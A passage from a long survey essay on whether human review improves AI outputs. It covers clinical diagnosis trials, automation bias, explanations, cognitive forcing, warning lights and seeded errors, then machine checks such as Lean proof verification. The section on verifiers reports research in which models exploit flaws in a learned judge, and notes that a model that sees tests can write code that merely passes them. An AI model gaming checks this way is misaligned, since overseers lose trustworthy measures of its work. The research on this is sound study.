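The students were right in 14 instances where the model was wrong and wrong in eight where it was right, so they finished six correct answers ahead. All but one of the model's 29 errors came from a single case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually diagnosed juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Its suggestion reduced the number of students with the right diagnosis from 25 of 34 to 18. Two students kept the right answer by asking the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease. The students beat the model overall because they already knew the answer to the one case it regularly got wrong.

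The table also shows why a better model could reverse the result. The students changed 11% of the right suggestions to wrong answers and corrected 48% of the wrong ones. By the formula for when review helps, review at those rates raises accuracy if the model is right less than about 81% of the time and lowers it if the model is right more often. With a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy after review would be 85%. The students' rates would shift as the model improved, because its remaining errors would be different and the students might trust it more.

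### Designing the collaboration

Members of the team behind the GPT-4 trial then tested whether a better procedure would close the gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 doctors worked on the same six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then compared the two analyses and criticised both. One group saw the model's analysis first and scored 85%. The other group answered first and scored 75%, then rose to 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

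Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the procedure, because unaided doctors and the model alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but the procedure also made doctors paste in the whole case, so the improvement is consistent with doctors in the first trial having asked poor questions. Doctors in the first trial were also less used to chatbots than those in the second, a year later. The final diagnosis earned only two of the 19 points for each case, so scores in both trials partly reflect how fully someone wrote out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, something language models do easily.

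The model's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. The model had instructions to ignore the doctor's answers, but in a sample of cases where the doctor went first, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, this happened in only 3% of cases. After doctors saw the model's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

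Pooling the medical trials adds little certainty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies of doctors working with language models. Combining two of them gave an estimated gain of 4.9 points in diagnostic and management scores over doctors alone, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Documentation quality improved, yet factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors working with AI did not always do better than it did. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, likewise found that teams rarely reach their full potential, and that junior clinicians gain more from AI than senior ones.

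People can still add something when their mistakes differ from the model's. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts diagnosed 200 cases and outperformed a model built on LLaMA-3.1. The model's diagnosis differed from the expert's in 42 cases, and the expert was wrong in 28 of them. Rechecking only those 42 cases could therefore have exposed 28 of the experts' 38 errors. Yet the model's help did not substantially improve the experts' diagnoses, because someone still has to work out which diagnosis, if either, is right.

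One way to avoid this problem is to combine the answers by a rule instead of leaving the choice to the doctor. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that did this with diagnoses from clinicians and several language models. The mixed groups outperformed both clinicians alone and models alone. This is good evidence that clinicians know things that models don't, but it doesn't support relying on a doctor's sign-off, since a doctor who reviews a draft can overrule it on every point.

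### The case for checking the system instead

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued from these results in JAMA that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who steps in to correct it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their argument. They say AI already does better than doctors at taking histories, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases, and they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

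Two reasons have been proposed for why doctors would make a superior system worse. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies and is strongest among experts. The other is the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared in plant operators, which researchers have documented among endoscopists who use AI.

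The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, though the two seem contradictory. The rheumatology students rejected some right suggestions and accepted some wrong ones within three cases. The 75% is a share of studies, so it doesn't show how often doctors override good advice. The Greek teachers who corrected marks deferred slightly more to an algorithm than to a colleague.

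The evidence that AI outperforms doctors is stronger on some points than others. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of them. That gap is large even if the subset was somewhat harder. A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but those doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally have. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that Neal and Vinod Khosla make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. They also dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 used older versions of ChatGPT, although their own case relies on the 2023 trial of GPT-4. Neal runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

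In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final choice and could overrule the AI for any reason. The results are therefore evidence against giving an unrestricted veto to someone whose judgment is worse than the AI's. They provide little evidence about narrow checks in which the reviewer has better information, such as a drug chart.

If unrestricted review does lower accuracy, hospitals need other safeguards. A hospital could test the system on cases with known answers, approve it only for the kinds of case where it does well, keep testing samples of its live output, and withdraw it if errors rise. The tests would need to run each case more than once, since GPT-4 gave different diagnoses to different doctors who pasted in the same text.

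Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a person supervising each case. A company would hold a provisional licence for two years and then need to match "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But if the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement and could treat patients before any independent validation. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions, which did not pass.

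### Rare disasters and unfamiliar patients

A system with a high average score can still make rare, severe errors. To be 95% confident that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 test cases with no fatal mistakes. Few hospitals could assemble that many, though far fewer would be enough to show that the system is usually right. Medical Economics also reports that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing.

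Rare errors are hard for human reviewers to catch too. But a hospital can require fixed checks for errors known to cause serious harm, such as checking the notes for a recent bleed whenever a draft includes a blood thinner, without asking a doctor to reconsider the whole draft.

Validation also applies only to patients like the ones in the tests. A system that works well on adult inpatients may do badly when the hospital opens a children's ward or a new disease arrives. The evidence gives little reason to expect clinicians to notice the problem before enough bad outcomes accumulate to show up in the monitoring. Few people in the heart-sound experiment realised that the AI was failing, and *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. When the patients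 change, it is therefore better to keep sampling the system's output than to assume that its users will report a problem.

### Who answers for the result

Parsons and Rodman, two physicians who worked on the GPT-4 trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a clinician must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome, and that AI cannot take on these responsibilities, however accurate it becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their reply in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

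The need for accountability is a strong argument for having a doctor decide on treatment with the patient, but a weaker one for having the doctor recheck each diagnosis. A doctor can take responsibility for a decision based on a validated result without rechecking it, as doctors already do with blood tests. A company can also be accountable. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, a patient who relied on the service would have a provider–patient relationship with it.

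The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, wants to keep doctors involved but limit their liability. Its chief executive told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In November, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, *Docs' AI angst*, 2026). Such protection is fair to a doctor who couldn't have found the error. But the proposal also implies that a doctor's presence will not always stop an error, and the more widely the protection applies, the less a doctor's signature makes anyone accountable.

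### What the patient says in the room

Most of these comparisons begin after someone has gathered the facts. A written case contains the relevant symptoms and test results, while a real patient may mention the important symptom last or not at all. An article that BMJ Digital Health & AI published in 2026, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, compares such tests to licensing exams, which isolate reasoning and leave out much of practice. The history of chess, where computers alone now beat human-computer teams, is a poor guide to medicine because both players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor has to find out the relevant facts.

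Robert Wachter, a physician who has written widely on AI in medicine, agrees that AI will often beat doctors on a curated set of facts, but doubts that it can yet get those facts from patients. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written version. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object, in a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One layperson described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which the patient would not have done. The objection is reasonable, although real patients also play down their symptoms.

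Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, a much more realistic test than written cases. An AI questioned each patient through an online chat and then recommended treatment. Doctors saw the patients and had access to these recommendations, but the treatments they chose were rated worse than the AI's. However, the doctors may not have read the recommendations, so the study may show how doctors perform when they ignore the AI rather than when they review its work.

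Wachter expects AI to learn eventually to build an accurate picture of a messy case, so this reply may not be valid for long. Until then, the doctor's contribution depends on her knowing things the system doesn't. If the woman with pneumonia mentions on her way out that she has been taking her husband's aspirin, the doctor can act on information that a system working only from the record would not have.

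A higher score may not make patients healthier, either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps in care without always improving outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so it is as much a caution against assuming that AI assistance helps patients as against assuming that autonomous AI does. Neither side of the JAMA dispute has a trial that randomly assigns real patients to AI alone or to AI with a doctor's review and measures how many are harmed.

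## Trials of ways to make review work better

Most proposals for improving review change what reviewers see or when they see it. A trial of such an aid has to count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct outputs they make wrong, because an aid that only makes people more suspicious will increase both. Suppose a warning banner raises the share of false statements a doctor corrects from 40% to 50%, and the share of true statements she makes false from 1% to 3%. In 1,000 statements, of which 950 are true, she would correct five more errors but introduce 19 more.

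### Explanations that people can check

Explainable AI gives reasons along with its recommendations. In most experiments, bad reasons did not alert people to bad recommendations, although designers had hoped they would. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task itself. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists a figure for each ingredient, checking the list is hardly easier than estimating the calories yourself.

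They tested this with mazes. In the first of five studies, 340 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

The drawn route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route followed the AI's wrong answers less often. An exploratory analysis found that they also picked the right exit more often, so they had not simply become warier of the AI.

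The other studies varied the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, left, up") contain the same information as a drawn route but are tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation in mazes of any size. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. This result has limited practical use, because software that could detect its own mistakes well enough to mark them could usually avoid making them. Paying a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, as predicted by models in which reviewers weigh effort against reward.

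Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the more general claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this. In all five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Because Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons after the results were published, the pattern looks neater than it would if they had predicted the results in advance.

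They also note that such checks can work in only one direction. A route that avoids the walls proves that an exit can be reached, but if a route crosses a wall, the exit might still be reachable another way. For the discharge summary, the closest equivalent to a drawn route is a link from "continue the blood thinner" to the latest entry for that drug.

### Fluent explanations

Language models usually give explanations in paragraphs. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such explanations in two experiments, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI system that was right about ten of the 12. Some saw only the system's prediction and confidence, while others also saw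 a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V.

When the AI was right, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. So people with written explanations were more inclined to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points overall because the AI was right five times out of six. At the same rates, the gain would disappear if the AI were right only 61% of the time.

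In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming skin diseases from photographs. Without help, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised that by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions hardly lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the AI's errors, but the doctors had very little accuracy to lose, since replacing their own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would not change their score.

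Their measure of deference has a similar problem, because it partly picks out people who didn't know the answer. It counts people who were never right when the AI was wrong, and there were more of them among 320 medical students than among the doctors. But each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get all of them wrong at least 69% of the time without deferring to the AI.

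Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With written explanations, the doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than it did without AI, which could help them decide which answers to check with a colleague.

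In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes.

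Their own breakdown gives little support to that explanation.

| Output from GPT-4 | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a brief answer. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the correct ones, and because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, showing the reasoning had no significant advantage.

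The ranked list did worst. Most radiologists followed its first entry even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so individual cases may explain much of the difference, but the gap is large enough to justify caution with lists.

Some explanations help experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate when the AI explained its predictions than when it gave predictions alone, and the benefit did not depend on their experience. The explanations may have helped because dermatologists could check them against the image, for example by looking for an irregular border the AI had mentioned. The study's measure averages performance on melanomas and on harmless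 lesions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching the AI's errors.

### Links to the evidence

Links to sources let readers check a chatbot's answer, but most readers don't follow them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked how people used the references in several chatbots' answers. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate. A lawyer who has to sign a brief would presumably click more often than these participants, who were trying out chatbots.

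Links could make review worse because people may take the presence of sources as a sign of credibility and not check them, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested this partly by attaching random citations to some answers. When people opened these citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations, so people who look seem to notice when a source is irrelevant. But people who checked more citations trusted the answers less. If they checked because they doubted the answers, links will help least with false sentences that raise no doubt.

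A correct citation can also support a wrong statement. The draft might link the blood thinner to the woman's admission medication list, which includes it. A doctor who opened the link would think the statement was right, because the team recorded its decision to stop the drug somewhere else. The draft doesn't mention the penicillin reaction at all, so the doctor has no link to check. A hospital could reduce the first problem by requiring a link to the most recent entry for each drug, and the second by having the software list the allergies and reactions in the record that the draft leaves out.

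For longer work, the reviewer can check a plan before the AI carries it out. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool for coding agents, which are AI systems that change software largely on their own. The tool lists an agent's assumptions and success criteria as separate items that a developer can challenge or edit. Before building it, the researchers interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming, limiting or passing through their review of such plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

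In a trial with 16 developers, those using the tool focused more of their changes on what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer on how the plan was presented. They felt more in control but took longer than with the agents' ordinary planning modes. The reported results describe how people reviewed the plans but don't include the share of faulty plans they caught.

### Making people think first

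Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they accept an answer. It came from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs as examples from those fields. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

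The trial tested three forms of forcing, in which participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
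| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, although people without AI still did far better on those meals. But forcing hardly improved overall accuracy, so people must have done worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% without forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions.

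That trade is acceptable when the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. If the same changes applied to a tool that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. This estimate is rough because it rests on small differences between averages, but it shows why a design that helps people using a poor AI may not help those using a good one. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex and tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best.

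Later studies often failed to find even the benefit on wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound study either. In the dermatology experiments, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate in the end than those who saw it first. Xu and colleagues still call their results clear evidence for letting people go first, because more participants counted as deferential when the AI went first. That measure is weak, so the equal final accuracy is more informative.

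The test closest to reviewing a draft is in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), where people wrote responses based on documents. In one condition, they had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not offset the harm from hallucinations, and people relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first. The study suggests this was a reaction to the extra effort, and proposes requiring people to think first only where the AI is not highly confident.

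Forming an answer before seeing the AI's can only help people whose own answers are reasonably good. It also delays advice that is usually good. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late suggestions barely improved it. None of these trials tested a partial version, in which a doctor would first list only the medicines she expects to see.

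### Traffic lights and confidence scores

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the team that tested wrong diagnostic advice, tried to warn doctors about particular answers. In it, 72 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

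The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The score combines sound and flawed cases, so if the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. Because the overall score rose, any harm the warnings did on sound cases must have been smaller than the benefit on flawed ones. But half the recommendations were wrong, which made caution much more useful than it would be with an accurate tool.

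The light was more than a nudge because it gave the doctors new information about each answer, produced by a machine check. According to the trial's registration, three language models rated each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were completely confident, and orange in between. The trial is good evidence that doctors will use a warning, but it doesn't show that they became better at finding errors without one. It also can't show whether the accuracy figure or the light helped, since the doctors got both together.

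The light may work less well on real mistakes, because the researchers had inserted the errors it was tested on. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and a model may well doubt an error that someone else put into its answer but be confident of one it made on its own. If all three models share a mistake, the light turns green, and the doctor has a reason to check the wrong answer less closely.

A plain confidence score has the same weakness, because it helps only if it is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Suppose the summary gave a score for each of its 40 statements, and the two false statements were among the five with the lowest scores. A doctor with 12 minutes could check those five and find both errors. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, checking those five would be no better than checking five at random, and she would find both errors about once in 78 attempts.

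Trials of confidence scores have had mixed results. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a group that saw a note giving the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than a group that saw only an explanation. But in the three exceptions in Fok and Weld's list, a recommendation and a confidence score were enough for people with AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. A score for the whole system is even less useful, because it doesn't show the doctor which statement to check.

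### Training and planted errors

Teaching people about AI's faults is the easiest remedy to propose and one of the least well tested. Everyone in the traffic-light trial had at least ten hours of training, and a warning evidently still helped them. But neither that trial nor the earlier one summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* had an untrained group, so neither can show what training achieves. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from clinical decisions that intervening when people make a decision improves accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

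A doctor also can't learn from general training how many errors she misses, and she may never hear about a false statement she approved. A hospital could measure how often its reviewers miss errors by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real drafts.

Airport security has a precedent called threat-image projection. While a screener examines X-ray images of real luggage, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to one of them. The screener soon finds out whether she caught it, and the airport learns how often screeners detect threats under normal working conditions. The screener also sees threats much more often than passengers carry them, which should counteract the loss of vigilance that comes from looking for something rare.

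Such direct feedback may be necessary, because doctors can fail to learn from outcomes alone. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors saw an AI's classification of patients alongside the results of a treatment. In one experiment, the treatment worked equally well for both groups of patients, and in the other it didn't work at all. The doctors trusted the classification in both experiments, and in the second they didn't realise that the treatment was useless. They had the information to correct the AI, but no one told them they had made a mistake.

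Planted errors are harder to use with documents than with luggage, because a screener sees many images in a shift while a doctor might sign ten summaries a week. If one summary in 50 contained a planted error, the doctor would see about ten a year. If she caught six, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. A hospital could therefore measure a whole department's detection rate within months, but would need to plant far more errors to assess one doctor.

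A planted error, such as a falsely listed blood thinner, can also harm someone, so the software must remove it before the summary reaches the family doctor, whether or not the reviewer noticed it. Realistic errors would include omissions, such as a missing penicillin reaction, and plausible but wrong intervals, since a doctor tested only on misspelled drug names will learn to look for misspellings. The hospital would also have to count how many true statements reviewers changed, or it would reward those who are suspicious of everything. Planting errors in AI-drafted documents is still a reasonable proposal, but no good trial supports it.

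### The aids compared

The table gives the best evidence for each aid. Where a trial measured only overall scores or behaviour, the aid's effect on how many errors reviewers catch is uncertain.

| Aid | Best evidence | Effect on errors caught | Cost in time or in correct advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that is quick to check | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Higher in the hardest mazes, no clear change in easier ones | Little; overall accuracy rose in the hardest mazes |
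| Written explanation | Xu and colleagues; Spitzer and colleagues | Lower for lay people; no clear gain for radiologists | More reading; people accepted more correct advice |
| Citations | *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Uncertain; people clicked about 12% of references at most | Time to open and read each source |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues | Right answers rose from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong; several later studies found no benefit | Extra effort; about 5 points fewer right answers when the AI was right |
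| Accuracy figure and traffic light | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | Probably higher; overall score rose by 7.6 points | Three models must rate each answer; effect on correct advice uncertain |
| Confidence score | Buçinca and colleagues; Fok and Weld | Mixed | Little time; misleading if the score is wrong |
| AI literacy training | NEJM Clinician | Unknown, because there was no untrained group | 20 hours for each doctor |
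| Seeded errors | Airport screening; no good trial on AI drafts | Unknown for AI drafts | Time spent on planted errors; possible harm if one stays in |

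## Checks done by machines

In those trials, people still had to find the errors, even with the aids. Software can do some of that work, and in mathematics it now does most of it.

### What a proof checker does

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language in which every symbol has one exact meaning. For example, a proof by induction that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n* shows that the claim is true for 0, and that if it is true for one number, it is true for the next. Lean checks that each step follows from its axioms or from results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

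Lean has a small program called the kernel whose only job is to check proofs. According to the Lean Language Reference, bugs in Lean's proof-finding tools don't threaten its soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever those tools produce. The kernel also checks proofs found by an AI, so the AI's mistakes don't threaten soundness either.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the best-known example. About 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The agents took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and verify it. No person had managed to prove this, but people could still check the proof, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence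 in the result.

People also have much less to read when Lean checks a proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines. To know that the theorem is true, people need to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious because they might exploit a bug in the software. It recommends checking them with a tool that runs each proof through several independently written kernels and compares the theorem's statement with a trusted version. One remaining risk is a human error in the trusted version.

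### The gap between the claim and the formal statement

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three parts of any machine check: the claim the author states, the artefact the software runs (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script), and the resulting verdict. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't establish that the artefact means the same as the claim. For example, a script can return a correct *p*-value for a different test from the one the paper describes.

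One of their examples is the claim that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 0.36788 to five decimal places. Lean disproved the claim when 0.37 was treated as exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded, but only the claim's author can say which she meant.

A mistranslation can also make a substantive claim trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, which means that at some point the function is at least as high as at every other point. If a translator reverses the order of "some point" and "every point", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is always true, because each point is as high as itself, and Lean would accept a proof of it. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of an AI translator's formal statements had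 changed in meaning.

Software that translates proofs for machine checking may be least faithful where the original is wrong. Experts reviewed how *LeanSide* (2026) had translated the steps of students' proofs, and judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the software had silently corrected a student's error because the step would otherwise have failed Lean's check. This is a serious fault in a tool meant to find errors, because the student gets credit for a step she didn't write.

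OpenAI's Navier–Stokes material has a milder version of this problem. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written paper with the Lean proof and found that some intermediate steps differ. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the argument in the paper is sound. A mathematician who wants to build on that argument still has to check it.

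Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often translation fails in ordinary use. They also give a more worrying practical example, Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checking for meaning. In its paper, Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been translated, but a Lean user who went through them said the accurate share was 0%.

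Eigner and colleagues propose to settle the list of claims before running any tool, to test both readings of an ambiguous claim, and to translate each artefact literally back into words for a person to compare with the original. They would also change one condition at a time and rerun the check, because if the artefact still passes without a condition that should matter, it never used that condition. The precautions are sensible, but Eigner and colleagues have so far tried only the first stage, on two claims.

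### Three properties of a good verifier

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) sets three requirements for a verifier. It should be sound, so that what it accepts is true. Checking an answer should take far less effort than producing it. The verifier should also be robust under optimisation, so that a model trained to pass it can't systematically get false claims accepted. Lean meets all three requirements for formal statements.

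They tested the third property with small puzzles in which a computer had to find a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs. For each puzzle, they generated many candidate programs and kept the one that a verifier scored highest. One of the two verifiers ran the programs, and the other had learned to judge them by surface features, such as which instructions they contained. A single random candidate matched about 8% of the examples. With 2,048 candidates, the program chosen by running them matched 83%. The learned verifier's choices improved up to about 512 candidates and then got worse, falling to 10%, although its scores kept rising. With so many candidates, the highest score increasingly went to a program that exploited a flaw in the verifier. In a larger set of puzzles, the quality of its choices levelled off instead of falling.

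When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a language model against a learned judge that stayed fixed, the judge's scores rose while performance on real tests fell by 90%. Updating the judge with a 10% stream of real test results kept performance six times as high as with the fixed judge. An organisation that relies on an AI judge should therefore keep checking it against known answers.

Software tests take little effort to run, and a failure is usually good evidence of a bug, but they cover only the inputs someone thought to try. A program that calculates children's doses by weight could pass tests for children of 10, 20 and 30 kilograms and still calculate a dose above the adult maximum for a 70-kilogram teenager. Eigner and colleagues cite a standard set of programming problems on which a substantial share of the solutions previously judged correct failed once researchers made the tests more thorough.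 Tests are also less reliable if the model can see them, because it can write code that passes those tests and does little else.

For critical software, engineers can prove that the code meets a formal specification, though the specification then becomes the weak point. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, in studies of industrial projects, a substantial share of the problems found during such proofs came from defects in the specification.

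Software can easily and reliably check whether a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database. A model can still pass this check by citing real cases that don't support the argument. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study in which legal tools that retrieved real documents still hallucinated on at least 17% of queries. Software that also checks whether a case supports the sentence citing it has to interpret both texts, which a simple lookup can't do.

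### Comparing a summary with the patient's record

VeriFact, the checking software that flagged the false reason for the breathing tube, uses a language model to split a summary into statements and the patient's notes into facts. It then searches for the facts most relevant to each statement, up to 50 in the best versions, and has the model judge whether those facts support the statement.

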